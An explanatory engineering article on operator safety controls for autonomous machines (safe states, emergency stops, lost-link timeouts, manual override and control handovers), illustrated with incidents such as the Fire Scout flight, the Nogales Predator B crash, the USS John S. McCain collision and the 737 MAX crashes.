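# Manual override, mission termination and learning-mode switches: operator safety controls in autonomous systems

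## What the machine should do when stopped or out of contact

Operators who supervise drones, driverless cars and other autonomous machines can have three kinds of control for when a machine misbehaves. Manual override takes authority over the machine's actions from its autonomy, the software that normally controls it, and gives it to the operator. Another control ends the mission, either with an abort, which the machine should survive, or with a termination, which stops it for good and may destroy it. A learning-mode switch stops the machine from changing its own decision logic as it operates.

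Someone has to choose in advance what condition a machine will enter when an operator stops it, or when a fault or lost radio link prevents the operator from controlling it. Engineers call this condition the safe state. The choice is easy for a lathe, because the spindle runs down once the power is cut. It is much harder for an aircraft, a car at speed or a two-legged robot, because switching one of these machines off can be the worst option.

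### Two definitions of a safe state

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a handbook of numbered rules ("precepts") for unmanned vehicles, with the prefix DSP for design and OSP for operation, gives two conflicting definitions of "safe state". The main text defines it as a state that poses an acceptable level of risk for the machine's current mode (the way people are operating it) and surroundings. For example, a weapon's "armed" state is unsafe during transport and storage but safe during an engagement, except to the enemy. The glossary defines a safe state as one in which the system cannot harm humans or other entities.

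Under the glossary's no-harm definition, an aircraft in flight has no safe state until it has landed and shut down, because every condition it can reach from cruise could hurt somebody. A one-tonne unmanned aircraft at 600 metres has about 5.9 megajoules of energy from its height alone. If everything on board failed, it would hit the ground at roughly 108 metres per second, ignoring drag. The engine can fail while the aircraft circles, flying home takes it over houses, and landing in the nearest field endangers anyone there. A deliberate crash on empty ground relies on the ground really being empty. No aircraft in flight could therefore follow precept DSP-11, under which a machine should go to a preconfigured safe state and mode after a safety-significant failure.

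The acceptable-risk definition at least lets the designer rank the bad options, and the ranking can change during the flight. For example, circling over the sea is a fine choice with three hours of fuel but a poor one with ten minutes. The drawback is that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and people running a late, over-budget programme have a strong incentive to allow more.

The no-harm definition, that the machine cannot hurt the person near it, is the right test when someone is about to walk up to the machine and touch it. Under Precept OSP-2, people should treat an unmanned system as unsafe until they can verify a safe state, including after it has been out of sight or out of contact. But the no-harm definition can't serve as a general target for a machine in motion.

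### Stopping with power and without it

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. Stop Category 0 immediately removes power from the motors and other actuators. Stop Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then removes it once the machine has stopped. Stop Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. Category 1 is useful for a machine with a heavy flywheel, because a powered drive can brake the wheel much faster than friction can. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, accepts only Categories 0 and 1, since a single fault could restart a stopped machine that still has power.

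Both of those categories end with the power off, so both assume that the machine is fail-passive, meaning that it becomes harmless when it loses power and control and stays harmless without further action. A fail-operational machine has enough spare equipment to keep performing its function after a fault. For road vehicles, SAE International, whose levels of driving automation most of the industry uses, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The remaining risk can still be large, for example when a car stops in a motorway lane.

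The fail-passive assumption can be wrong even for ordinary hardware. One mishap the US Department of Defense lists is an unmanned ground vehicle that loses communications on a slope and keeps rolling until it hits people or other vehicles. Cutting the power won't stop it unless it has spring brakes, which power holds open and springs clamp shut. Designers can therefore sometimes make a machine fail-passive by choosing suitable parts.

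### A robot that falls when switched off

A walking humanoid falls over when its power is cut, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop. Spring brakes can hold a robot's joints without power, but no equivalent device is sold for keeping its balance. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a feasibility study from Siemens, and try to find exactly where in the chain of safety equipment it lies.

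They surrounded the robot with parts that engineers already know how to certify, then looked at what remained. The robot, a commercial humanoid called the Unitree G1 EDU, carried one-inch cubes between two stations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it, guarded the open side. When something broke a beam or someone pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a stop message wirelessly over PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers, times and checks every message. Software on the robot then commanded its own balancing program to come to a standing halt. The halt latched, so the robot could not move again until a person had cleared the cause and acknowledged it on a panel. If valid messages stopped arriving, a timer set to at most 192 milliseconds ran out and the robot halted without a stop message.

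In Siemens's reference design for an ordinary machine, the final element of such a chain is a pair of contactors, heavy switches that cut the motor current. The pair's calculated rate of dangerous failure is about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the humanoid cell, a radio link, an ordinary onboard computer and a proprietary balancing program do that job, and nobody has a failure figure for them. Ding and colleagues do not claim to have closed this gap.

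They did test loss of communication while the robot was moving. They cut the connection in four ways (switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, disconnecting the wired uplink, and stopping the safety controller), three times each. In all twelve trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without toppling.

That is encouraging, but there were only twelve trials. If they were independent, twelve successes out of twelve are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true fall rate of up to 22%, which is far from one failure in a billion hours. The risk of a fall also depends on when in the step the robot is stopped. With both feet down it can slow quickly, but in mid-step it must first place the swinging foot, and an abrupt freeze can itself cause a fall. Ding and colleagues don't break down their results by phase of step. They also left the intrusion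 and emergency-stop trials, during walking and during handling, for a later study.

The paper's worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds may also be too low. Adding up the longest value for every stage, including the full 192 milliseconds for the radio, gives nearly 1.3 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, someone who breaks the beam covers about two metres before the robot stops. The cell's shorter side is only 1.5 metres, and the robot may be walking towards the curtain in the meantime.

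Ding and colleagues tentatively liken their halt to Stop Category 1, but warn that the classification depends on whether and when the power goes off. If the robot keeps standing under motor power until somebody restarts it, the power never goes off, and the halt looks much more like Category 2, which ISO 13850 does not accept for an emergency stop. A further step in which the robot sits or kneels and then cuts its own power could resolve this, as could a standard written for machines that balance, but neither exists for this robot yet.

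### Choosing the stop before the failure

A humanoid that has lost its communication link still has a working computer. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2024; first presented at a conference in 2020) addresses the harder case of an automated car in which every electrical and electronic part may have failed at once.

Their design sets the braking strength before the electronics fail. The car carries hydraulic fluid under pressure, and a valve determines how hard that pressure would apply the brakes. While the electronics are working, a planner resets the valve every quarter of a second to the braking strength that best suits the traffic at that moment. A watchdog signal keeps the pressure locked away. If the signal stops for any reason, the lock opens and the car brakes at the last setting, without sensing its surroundings.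 A moderate force holds the steering wheel at its current angle, so the car follows a predictable arc but a person on board can still turn the wheel.

Braking as hard as possible every time would be simpler, and sometimes wrong. Suppose that another car is close behind and a busy road crosses ahead. Stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, so at 30 metres per second the hardest setting, 9 m/s², stops the car in 50 metres and invites a collision from behind, while the gentlest, 1 m/s², takes 450 metres and carries it through the crossing. The right value is somewhere between, and it changes constantly. Nobody can predict when within the next quarter-second the failure will come, so the planner averages over every possible moment and takes the braking strength with the lowest expected penalty:

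*a*\* = arg minₐ (1/Δ*t*) ∫ *P*(*t*_fail, *a*) d*t*_fail

Here Δ*t* is the quarter-second interval and *P* is the sum of the risks at each place and time that the car would pass through or stop in. Stopping on a railway crossing, for instance, can carry a heavy penalty. The valve takes up to 0.08 seconds to move, so up to 32% of failures could occur while it is between two settings, and the calculation includes those too.

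Duerr and colleagues tested the planner on random risk maps and simulated traffic. Its results matched those of a direct calculation and took about 11% of the computing time. These tests support the accuracy of the calculation more than the safety of the manoeuvre. The plan does not account for a child who steps into the road after the failure, so the car will not swerve to avoid them.

Still, the design lets a car with no working electronics stop in a way that depends on its situation, which had looked impossible. It is also a very literal implementation of a "preconfigured safe state". A preconfigured response is weak because whoever configures it has to imagine the failure in advance. The US Department of Defense gives an example, under DSP-11 itself, of how this can go wrong. When an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped, the boat detected the failure, went to its preset safe state as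 designed, and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel.

The boat followed the precept as written, but the preset did not suit the failure that triggered it, because thrust without steering makes a boat circle. The handbook's remedy is a remote shut-off switch. That would have worked here, assuming a live link and open water, but upwind of rocks a drifting boat is not much safer than a circling one. DSP-11's notes tell designers to make the preset depend on factors such as location, operating environment and damage, which is sound advice but takes a lot of work to follow.

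### The car that left its safe state

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator that November, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and so commanded the car to pull over when it should have kept it stationary. The recall corrected that response in 950 vehicles.

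Pulling over is a reasonable preset. A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance, and after a minor scrape on the door the kerb is the better place to be. But the taxi had already stopped and was in, or close to, a minimal risk condition. It left that condition for one that its designers had ranked higher on the assumption that the way there was clear. The ranking was fine, but nobody had established that it was safe to move from one to the other.

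A latched stop like the one in the Siemens cell, where nothing moves until a person has looked, would have prevented the dragging. It would also leave more cars stopped in traffic lanes, perhaps for a long time. But when a vehicle has just hit something it cannot identify, staying stopped unnecessarily seems much less harmful than moving again too soon.

### When no command can arrive

Latching works only if a person can reach the machine, in person or by radio. During a lost link, the loss of the communication path between operator and machine, nobody can. Manual override, abort and remote shut-off all stop working at the same time, and the machine follows the instructions someone loaded earlier.

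The machine first has to detect that it has lost contact. Silence alone is not enough evidence, because the operator may have no new orders. The control station therefore sends a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals that shows the link is working. The heartbeat should come from the same software that sends the commands and travel by the same path; otherwise it can continue after the command software has frozen. The machine also needs to send a heartbeat back, since a link can fail in only one direction. The US Department of Defense adds that the control display should alert the operator immediately to an unexpected loss of contact, and that machines should be able to distinguish it from a planned one, such as a vessel's scheduled radio silence.

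A missed heartbeat starts a clock. If nothing valid arrives before the timeout, the machine begins its preset response. For a vehicle there are roughly four to choose from:

- Hold: circle, hover or stand still. This is cheap and easy to undo, and it gives the link time to come back. It also burns fuel, and if a hill is blocking the radio, waiting behind the hill will not help.
- Return: head for home or for an agreed point. Flying back towards the antenna often restores the link by itself, but the machine needs to navigate in order to do it.
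- Land, or pull up: this ends the exposure soonest, at a spot that nobody may have inspected.
- Terminate: end the flight for good, by destruction if need be. Some rockets and test vehicles do this automatically on loss of signal, where leaving the range would be worse than losing the vehicle.

Returning home after losing contact can fail when a drone navigates by GPS, because a jammer that blocks the radio link may also block GPS. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, listed vulnerabilities in command and control among the obstacles to civil drone flights and noted that civil drones rely on unencrypted GPS signals.

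Designers who specify no response are still deciding how the machine will behave. In one of the US Department of Defense's examples, an aircraft with no return points in its navigation software flies on out of range. A ground vehicle in another example responds better, driving itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed and using sensors to detect obstacles behind it. Under precept OSP-7, operators should be able to set alternative recovery points before or during the mission, because the machine may run too low on fuel to return home.

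Meanwhile, old commands may still be in the system. A relay might store an instruction to turn west and deliver it forty seconds late, when there is a mast to the west. The handbook therefore suggests limiting how many undelivered messages stay valid and for how long, and setting a time of validity for every safety-significant command. In practice, each command carries a time stamp and a sequence number, and the machine discards anything too old or out of order. If commands are valid for two seconds, an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second will be at most 60 metres from where the operator thought it was when it acts on one. This only works if the clocks agree. If they have drifted three seconds apart, the safeguard may itself cause a lost link by making the machine reject every fresh command.

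When the link returns, the machine often should not resume the mission where it broke off. In one DSP-11 example, an aircraft loses its link just after the operator has energised its weapons and commanded them to fire. On reconnection, the aircraft and weapons should default to the planned or expected state. More generally, the machine should continue its preset response, report its condition, and leave that response only when an operator who has checked the report gives a new command. Requiring the link to stay up for a while before accepting such a command, say ten seconds, also helps. At the edge of radio range a link can drop and return every few seconds, and the aircraft would otherwise keep turning for home and turning back.

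### Choosing the timeout

A longer timeout keeps brief losses of contact from ending the mission, but it also lets the machine travel farther with nobody controlling it. This trade-off is easy to calculate for a hypothetical aircraft.

Suppose the machine flies at 30 metres per second and should receive ten heartbeats a second, but the radio loses one in ten at random. A false alarm occurs when *n* heartbeats in a row go missing after one that arrived, which happens at a rate of *f*(1 − *p*)*pⁿ*, with *f* = 36,000 heartbeats an hour and *p* = 0.1. Five misses in a row (half a second) occur about once in three hours, and ten in a row (one second) about once in 35 years. On this model, a one-second timeout looks excellent.

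The model is wrong because real losses come in clumps, such as when the aircraft banks and its wing blocks the antenna, or when a ridge gets in the way. If we add six such fades an hour, with exponentially distributed lengths averaging two seconds, then on average 6e^(−*T*/2) fades per hour will outlast a timeout of *T* seconds.

| Timeout | Distance flown before the response begins | False alarms from random losses | False alarms from fades |
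|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 15 m | one in 3 hours | 4.7 an hour |
| 1 s | 30 m | one in 35 years | 3.6 an hour |
| 5 s | 150 m | practically none | one in 2 hours |
| 10 s | 300 m | practically none | one in 25 hours |
| 20 s | 600 m | practically none | one in 3,700 hours |

With a one-second timeout, the aircraft returns home several times an hour. A twenty-second timeout nearly eliminates these returns, but lets the aircraft fly 600 metres with nobody in control.

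The timeout usually depends on how far the aircraft is from the nearest place it must not enter. If that boundary is 500 metres ahead and the aircraft needs 100 metres to turn, it can keep flying for 400 metres, or about 13 seconds, before it has to turn. A timeout that long will raise a false alarm roughly once in 110 hours, which most operators could accept. If the boundary is 200 metres ahead, the longest allowable wait drops to 3.3 seconds, with a false alarm about every hour. No timeout is adequate at that distance, so the operator needs a slower aircraft, a second radio or a mission further from the boundary.

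Designers can also set a separate timeout for each response, with shorter timeouts for less disruptive responses. An aircraft that can hover might hold its position after one second without contact, which causes little disruption even at several false alarms an hour, and turn for home only after thirteen seconds.

The Siemens cell is at the short end of this range because its robot never leaves the coverage of one access point, so the designers did not have to allow for delays in switching between several. The shorter timeout also let them put the light curtain closer to the robot. Ding and colleagues have data on this benefit, but they have yet to measure how often the system stops the robot unnecessarily or how much packet loss the timeout can tolerate.

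### The Fire Scout flight of August 2010

All of this assumes that the preset response works when needed. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter made by Northrop Grumman, from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, according to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal (2010), the ground operators lost contact with it. The Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to base if this happened, but it instead flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington.

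A Navy captain's statement in The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) puts the distance at 23 miles (FlightGlobal gives the equivalent 20 nautical miles). A Navy spokesman told CBS News, in *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, that the operators had no communication with the helicopter for about 20 minutes and that it was some 40 miles from the city. They regained control by switching to another ground control station, and the helicopter landed at Webster Field, an annex of the base. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* found no reported conflicts with other aircraft. The helicopter was preset to land if it lost contact, according to Flying, or to return to base, according to FlightGlobal, but it did neither when contact was lost.

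The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its preprogrammed procedures. The Register also mentions an unfortunate action by a user. Neither explanation is detailed enough to show which line of logic failed, or to settle whether a better timeout or a different preset would have helped, though they probably wouldn't have, since the response itself failed.

The Navy pointed out that the Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours with no similar incident before this one. That is limited reassurance, because lost-link software runs only when the link is down. The relevant count is the number of link losses the fleet had been through, which could be small even after 1,000 hours. Testers can raise that number by cutting the link on purpose, repeatedly and by different means, somewhere that a wrong turn does no harm, as the Siemens group did with its robot. The recovery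 came from a second ground station that did not share the first one's problem, and the onboard response contributed nothing.

The Navy restricted the aircraft's operation and wrote a software fix. It also moved the flights to Yuma, Arizona. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) gave 20 September as the date for resuming them. Under the acceptable-risk definition, the move is itself a safety measure, because the same wrong turn is less dangerous over desert than on the edge of Washington.

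## Manual override: how control passes from machine to operator

A preset response is meant for times when nobody can communicate with the machine. If the link works but the machine is doing the wrong thing, the operator can drive or fly it manually instead.

Manual override transfers authority over a machine's actions from its autonomy to the operator. Authority here means that the motors, valves and control surfaces follow only one party's commands. Under precept OSP-9 in the US Department of Defense handbook, the operator should be able to take control "as appropriate and feasible" when someone has compromised the machine's security, a function has degraded, or the machine is physically damaged. According to the handbook, the operator won't be able to take control in some situations.

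### What counts as an override

If a survey drone is flying autonomously towards a crane, the operator can intervene in several ways, most of which are not manual overrides.

If the drone displays its planned path and waits for approval, the operator can veto that path. The drone then picks another, possibly just as bad, and keeps flying itself. The operator could also send a new waypoint on the far side of the crane, but the same software would carry out that instruction. If the software has the drone's position wrong, the drone will also fly the wrong course to the new waypoint.

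Under shared control, the autonomy keeps flying while the operator moves the stick, and the drone follows a mixture of the two commands. Lane-keeping assistance in cars works like this, with the driver and a motor turning the same wheel. This is comfortable while the two roughly agree, but if one steers left around a crane and the other steers right, the average can take the drone straight into it. An abort makes the drone give up its mission and, for example, hover, but the operator still isn't flying it. Only a manual override takes the flying away from the autonomy and gives it to the operator.

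Real machines mix these categories. *Autonomous Electric Race Car Design* (Funk, Alatur and colleagues, 2017) describes a small electric car that students at ETH Zurich converted to drive itself up a Swiss mountain pass, always with a person in the driving seat. If the driver puts more than 7.5 newton-metres of torque on the steering wheel, he regains the steering, but the automatic speed control also switches off and the car makes a full emergency stop, which he may not have wanted. This combination of override and abort seems reasonable on a narrow road at 30 kilometres an hour, but it would not be on a motorway. The torque threshold is also a compromise, since the students had to set it high enough that a rough road couldn't trigger it.

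### Three conditions

For an override to work, the autonomous controller must lose authority, the operator must gain it, and the operator must be able to see that both have happened. Any one of these can fail while the others succeed.

The students gave the ETH car's autonomous system extra batteries, which can run it for about 15 minutes if the car's 12-volt supply fails. The batteries protect against a sudden loss of control, but they also keep the automation driving if someone cuts the 12-volt supply to stop it. The students therefore fitted a separate button by the driver's seat that physically cuts power to all the actuators. The driver can also use the pedal to brake harder than the automation, whatever the computers are doing.

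Disengaging the autonomous system is often easier than giving the operator working control. If a drone pilot switches to manual when the aircraft is just beyond the handset's range, the autopilot gives up control but the pilot cannot take over.

The third condition usually fails at the display. A light that comes on when the operator presses "manual" shows only that the operator pressed the button. If the command never reached the machine, the operator is moving a stick that does nothing. The notes to Precept DSP-3 therefore call for the machine's real-time status as well as its commanded status, and DSP-10's examples include an independent display of which control entity, the human or software authorised to command the machine, is responsible for it.

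### Where to put the switch

AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale research truck built at Georgia Tech, weighs about 22 kilograms and can reach 90 kilometres an hour. Students crash it fairly often. *AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes three layers of protection for the truck.

The first layer is a relay in the throttle line, controlled by a button on a hobby radio transmitter. The relay needs power to stay closed and monitors the quality of the radio signal, so a power failure or a bad signal automatically disconnects the throttle. The second layer is the manual override itself, a hardware selector with one input for commands from the onboard computer and another for commands from the operator's transmitter. Another button on the transmitter chooses between them. The third layer is a software message called runstop, which makes a program on the truck's computer disable autonomous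 driving. Its advantage is that one press on a stop box halts every truck within radio range.

The relay and the selector bypass the computer and its WiFi, but runstop depends on both. If the computer freezes, the program that receives the runstop message stops running, but the selector still works.

Some invented numbers show how much the selector's independence matters. Suppose the computer freezes once in 1,000 hours, and an independent selector fails on one press in 1,000. The operator then faces a frozen machine with no override about once in a million hours. If the override is only a message to the frozen computer, that happens once in 1,000 hours. Partial dependence is easy to build in by accident, even when the wiring diagram shows two separate boxes. If one computer fault in twenty also disables the selector, perhaps because both draw on the same battery, the operator has no override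 for a frozen machine about once in 20,000 hours, fifty times as often as with full independence.

AutoRally's relay and selector aren't fully independent either, because they share a transmitter and a receiver. To compensate, the relay opens when the signal fails. Opening the relay does not necessarily stop the truck, because the throttle signal it cuts also carries the rear brake command. Goldfain and colleagues acknowledge that the truck lacks a true emergency stop, which would disconnect the actuators from power, because of limited space, money and battery capacity.

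In the Department of Defense handbook, OSP-10, on aborting a mission, calls for a function separate from manual operation and from the AI software, and suggests a separate command pathway to prevent common-cause failure, where a single fault disables both. OSP-9, on manual control, has no similar note, even though a frozen computer would block both manual control and an abort. A designer who read only OSP-9 might think an on-screen button that sends a request to the autonomy computer is enough.

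NASA separated the two paths by using two pilots. *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, by Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, describes tests of experimental control software in September 2010 on a 54-pound jet-powered model airliner. A safety pilot with a hobby transmitter took off, climbed and flipped a switch that passed control to a research pilot in a ground station. The research pilot's commands went through the experimental software on the ground and then up a separate radio link. The safety pilot was in charge throughout and could take the aircraft back at any time with the same switch.

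The onboard control unit also sent down data showing whose commands it was following. This satisfies the third condition much better than a panel light does, because the data comes from the device that switched control. The drawback of this arrangement was that the aircraft had to stay where the safety pilot could see it, within about half a mile.

The research pilot also had a fallback. The ground software had three modes, only one of which could be active at a time. The simplest passed the pilot's stick movements to the control surfaces without using any sensors, so a bad sensor could not corrupt it. The experimental code ran on a separate processor. But both pilots' commands went through the same onboard unit, and a failure there would have kept the switch from working. Every override has some last shared part like this, which the designer can at least keep simple enough to test thoroughly.

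In both of these designs a person has to notice the problem, which may take too long in a fighter. The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16 that has been flown by machine-learning software, can therefore also disengage the software automatically. The Air Current reports that a system first proven in the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" switches off the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers call this run-time assurance.

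Stabilising the aircraft first matters because the pilot would otherwise take over at the most difficult moment. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said that after a trip things still seem to get worse before they slowly improve. He rated every flight test so far as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. But the system trips only when the aircraft exceeds a predefined limit, so the safety pilot still needs to watch for other problems, such as the aircraft flying smoothly towards the wrong airfield.

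### Changing over without a jolt

At the moment of transfer, the operator's controls will probably not match what the autonomy was commanding. Suppose a car is driving itself round a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, at 25 metres per second. With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a steering ratio of 16 to 1, the steering wheel must be turned about 5 degrees to the left. If a remote operator takes over with their wheel centred, the steering command drops to zero and the car goes straight on. Its distance from the curve is roughly *d*²/2*R*, where *d* is the distance travelled and *R* the radius, so it is 0.6 metres off after one second and 2.5 metres, most of a lane, after two.

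Engineers avoid this by matching the outputs, which they call bumpless transfer. When control switches, the system stores the difference between the autonomy's last command and the position of the operator's control, here 5 degrees, and adds it to the operator's input, so the car stays on the bend. The system then reduces the difference to zero over, say, four seconds, while the operator adds the missing steering at 1.25 degrees per second. Alternatively, a motor can turn the operator's wheel to the right position before the switch, or the system can ignore a control until the operator has moved it through the value currently in use.

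NASA's ground software changed modes with linear faders, which faded in the new mode's commands while fading out the old ones at the same rate. This works when both sets of commands are sensible. But if the operator takes over because the autonomy has failed, the failed output still affects the commands sent until the fade ends. If a fault has turned the wheel to 20 degrees and the operator is correctly holding 5, then halfway through a two-second fade the car gets 12.5 degrees, two and a half times what the bend needs. Storing the difference is no better here, because the system would store 15 degrees of error and add it to the operator's steering.

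So one switch may need to behave in two ways. In a routine handover, control can pass gradually to the operator. An emergency override should probably act at once, even if that causes a jolt, or match a position from before the fault, if the system can work out when the fault began.

### Passing control between stations

Operators also pass machines to one another, such as when an aircraft flies out of range of the first station or the first operator has too much to do. Under OSP-12, one operator should be in positive and active control throughout the handover. If the two operators are apart, they first establish two-way communication. The gaining station then receives all the data it needs to operate the machine and confirms receipt. The losing operator keeps flying until that confirmation, then sends the message to take control.

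If that last message doesn't arrive, the losing operator believes that the handover is complete, the gaining operator is still waiting, and nobody is flying. An acknowledgement doesn't solve the problem, because it can fail to arrive too. It is safer for the machine to accept commands from only one station at a time and report which one. The losing operator then keeps flying until the report names the other station. The downlink on NASA's model airliner provided this kind of report.

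OSP-12 also assumes that the losing station works. According to the handbook, a station with technical problems may be unable to transfer control, and another operator may have to take it. Designers therefore need two procedures, a cooperative handover and a way to seize control without the other station's help. The seizure procedure is dangerous if someone uses it by mistake, and useless if it puts the machine in the wrong configuration. Two accidents show these problems, though neither involved taking over from an autonomous pilot.

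### The Predator B at Nogales, 2006

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B unmanned aircraft was flying for US Customs and Border Protection when the pilot's console froze. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described what followed in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. The condition lever on whichever console was flying the aircraft controlled the engine. Moving it forward opened the fuel valve, the middle position closed the valve, and moving it aft feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera operator's console, the same lever normally adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle position, which locked the iris. When the pilot switched control to that console, the lever's middle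 position shut off the engine. A checklist required him to match the levers before switching, but he did not consult it.

Control had passed from the frozen console to the second one, as intended. Recorded data later confirmed that the second console was working, but the pilot could not see this. The head-up display showed no flight graphics because the camera operator did not need them. Engine data appeared lower down, among other warnings in no order of priority, and every fault had the same alarm tone. The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, and found it hard to tell whether the second console had frozen too.

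According to the NTSB, he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Instead he sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route. With the engine stopped, it glided below the radio's line of sight and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the ground station. Its letter also describes an earlier incident that gives strong reason to blame the lever. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft, operated by the US Coast Guard, shut down after the crew switched positions, though they managed to restart it.

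One proposal after the crash was to block a transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This would have kept the engine running at Nogales, but it could also block a takeover in an emergency, and a frozen console may not report its lever positions correctly. A better rule might be to leave the fuel valve where it is until the pilot has moved the lever on the new console to the matching position. The pilot would get control of the aircraft immediately, and the engine would keep running.

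### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The crew decided to move control of the engines from one bridge console to another. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists this decision among the failures because the waterway was so busy. The crew accidentally moved steering to the other console as well, and the helmsman, who could no longer steer from his own, reported a loss of steering. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that the ship could still be steered from the other console.

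Before the transfer, the helmsman had been holding the rudder between 1 and 4 degrees to the right to counter the current, according to The Diplomat (2017). The crew had not matched the consoles, so at the transfer the rudder went to zero and the current pushed the ship left. A sailor then slowed only the left-hand engine, which turned the ship further left. When the emergency station at the stern took over the steering, its rudder setting was almost as far left as it could go. The crew regained proper control about three minutes after the reported loss, according to the Navy report quoted by Paradies (2017). This was too late to prevent the collision, which killed ten sailors and injured 48.

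Authority over the steering passed cleanly between stations, and each station could move the rudder when it had authority. But the third condition was not met, because the people on the bridge did not know which station had control.

The steering on the destroyer John S McCain was in a setting called backup manual. The Maritime Executive notes that two sailors normally had to act to complete a transfer of steering control, but backup manual removed that requirement. The NTSB's summary, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, lists the use of backup manual as a contributing factor and the Navy's poor oversight, training and procedures as the main cause.

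Such a mode is useful when a console freezes, because another station can take over the steering without waiting for someone at the frozen one. At Nogales, a rule requiring action at both consoles would have kept the pilot from transferring control. But the McCain's crew was using an emergency mode for routine sailing, so one sailor's mistake was enough to transfer the steering. WorkBoat reports that the NTSB recommended using the computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency. That seems right, provided crews practise changing modes.

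The NTSB found that pressing the ship's emergency-override-to-manual button would have restored steering, according to the findings reproduced in PassageMaker. Nobody pressed it, because the crew misunderstood what it did, according to Professional Mariner.

The NTSB also concluded, as quoted in Riviera, that the touchscreens' design made the operators' errors more likely, since a touchscreen lacks the feel and visible position of a mechanical lever. This is plausible for the mismatched engines, because two physical levers side by side would have been hard to misread. But mechanical levers don't prevent every error, since the one at Nogales was in plain view and still shut off the fuel.

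### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots tried to take control back from software called MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. It did this by using an electric motor to move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could operate the same motor with thumb switches.

MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that could push the nose down, worked only when the autopilot was off. The pilots were flying by hand when it acted, and most people would have said they had control. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly. The captain trimmed the nose back up more than twenty times. Each input interrupted the software, which started again five seconds after he stopped. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Switching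 off the autopilot had not given the pilots sole control, because MCAS could still move the tail.

Two cutout switches could disconnect the electric motor, but the thumb switches also worked through that motor. With it disconnected, the pilots had only a hand wheel, which turned the stabiliser's screw through cables.

In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cutout switches, which stopped the automation from moving the stabiliser and left the pilots to trim it with a hand wheel. They apparently could not turn the wheel; according to the preliminary report that Ethiopia's accident investigators published that April, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said that it wasn't working. The stabiliser was still set nose-down, and the captain was pulling back hard to hold the nose up, which puts a heavy load on the screw that moves the stabiliser. The aircraft was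 also flying faster than its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Air loads grow with the square of speed, so other things being equal they are about 2.4 times as high at 340 knots as at 220.

The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the thumb switches about two and a half minutes after the cutout, so the motor must have been back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

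The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the NTSB later argued, in comments on Ethiopia's final report, that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. The wheel would have been easier to turn at a lower speed. But this means the override worked only within a range of speeds, and a crew that had just lost control of the aircraft's pitch would have had difficulty staying within that range. Testing a hand control on the ground, or in gentle flight, would not reveal this limit.

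On the previous generation of the 737, one of the two cutoff switches disconnected only the automatic commands and left the thumb switches working. On the MAX, either cutoff switch disconnected both the automatic commands and the thumb switches. With the older arrangement, the crew could probably have shut out MCAS and still used the motor to bring the nose up.

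## Whether the operator can take over in time

Calling a machine safe because a person can take over relies on five assumptions: the operator will notice the fault, understand it and decide to act, the command will reach the machine before the harm happens, and the operator will then do better than the machine would have done alone. If each assumption held 90% of the time when the earlier ones had held, the takeover would succeed only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

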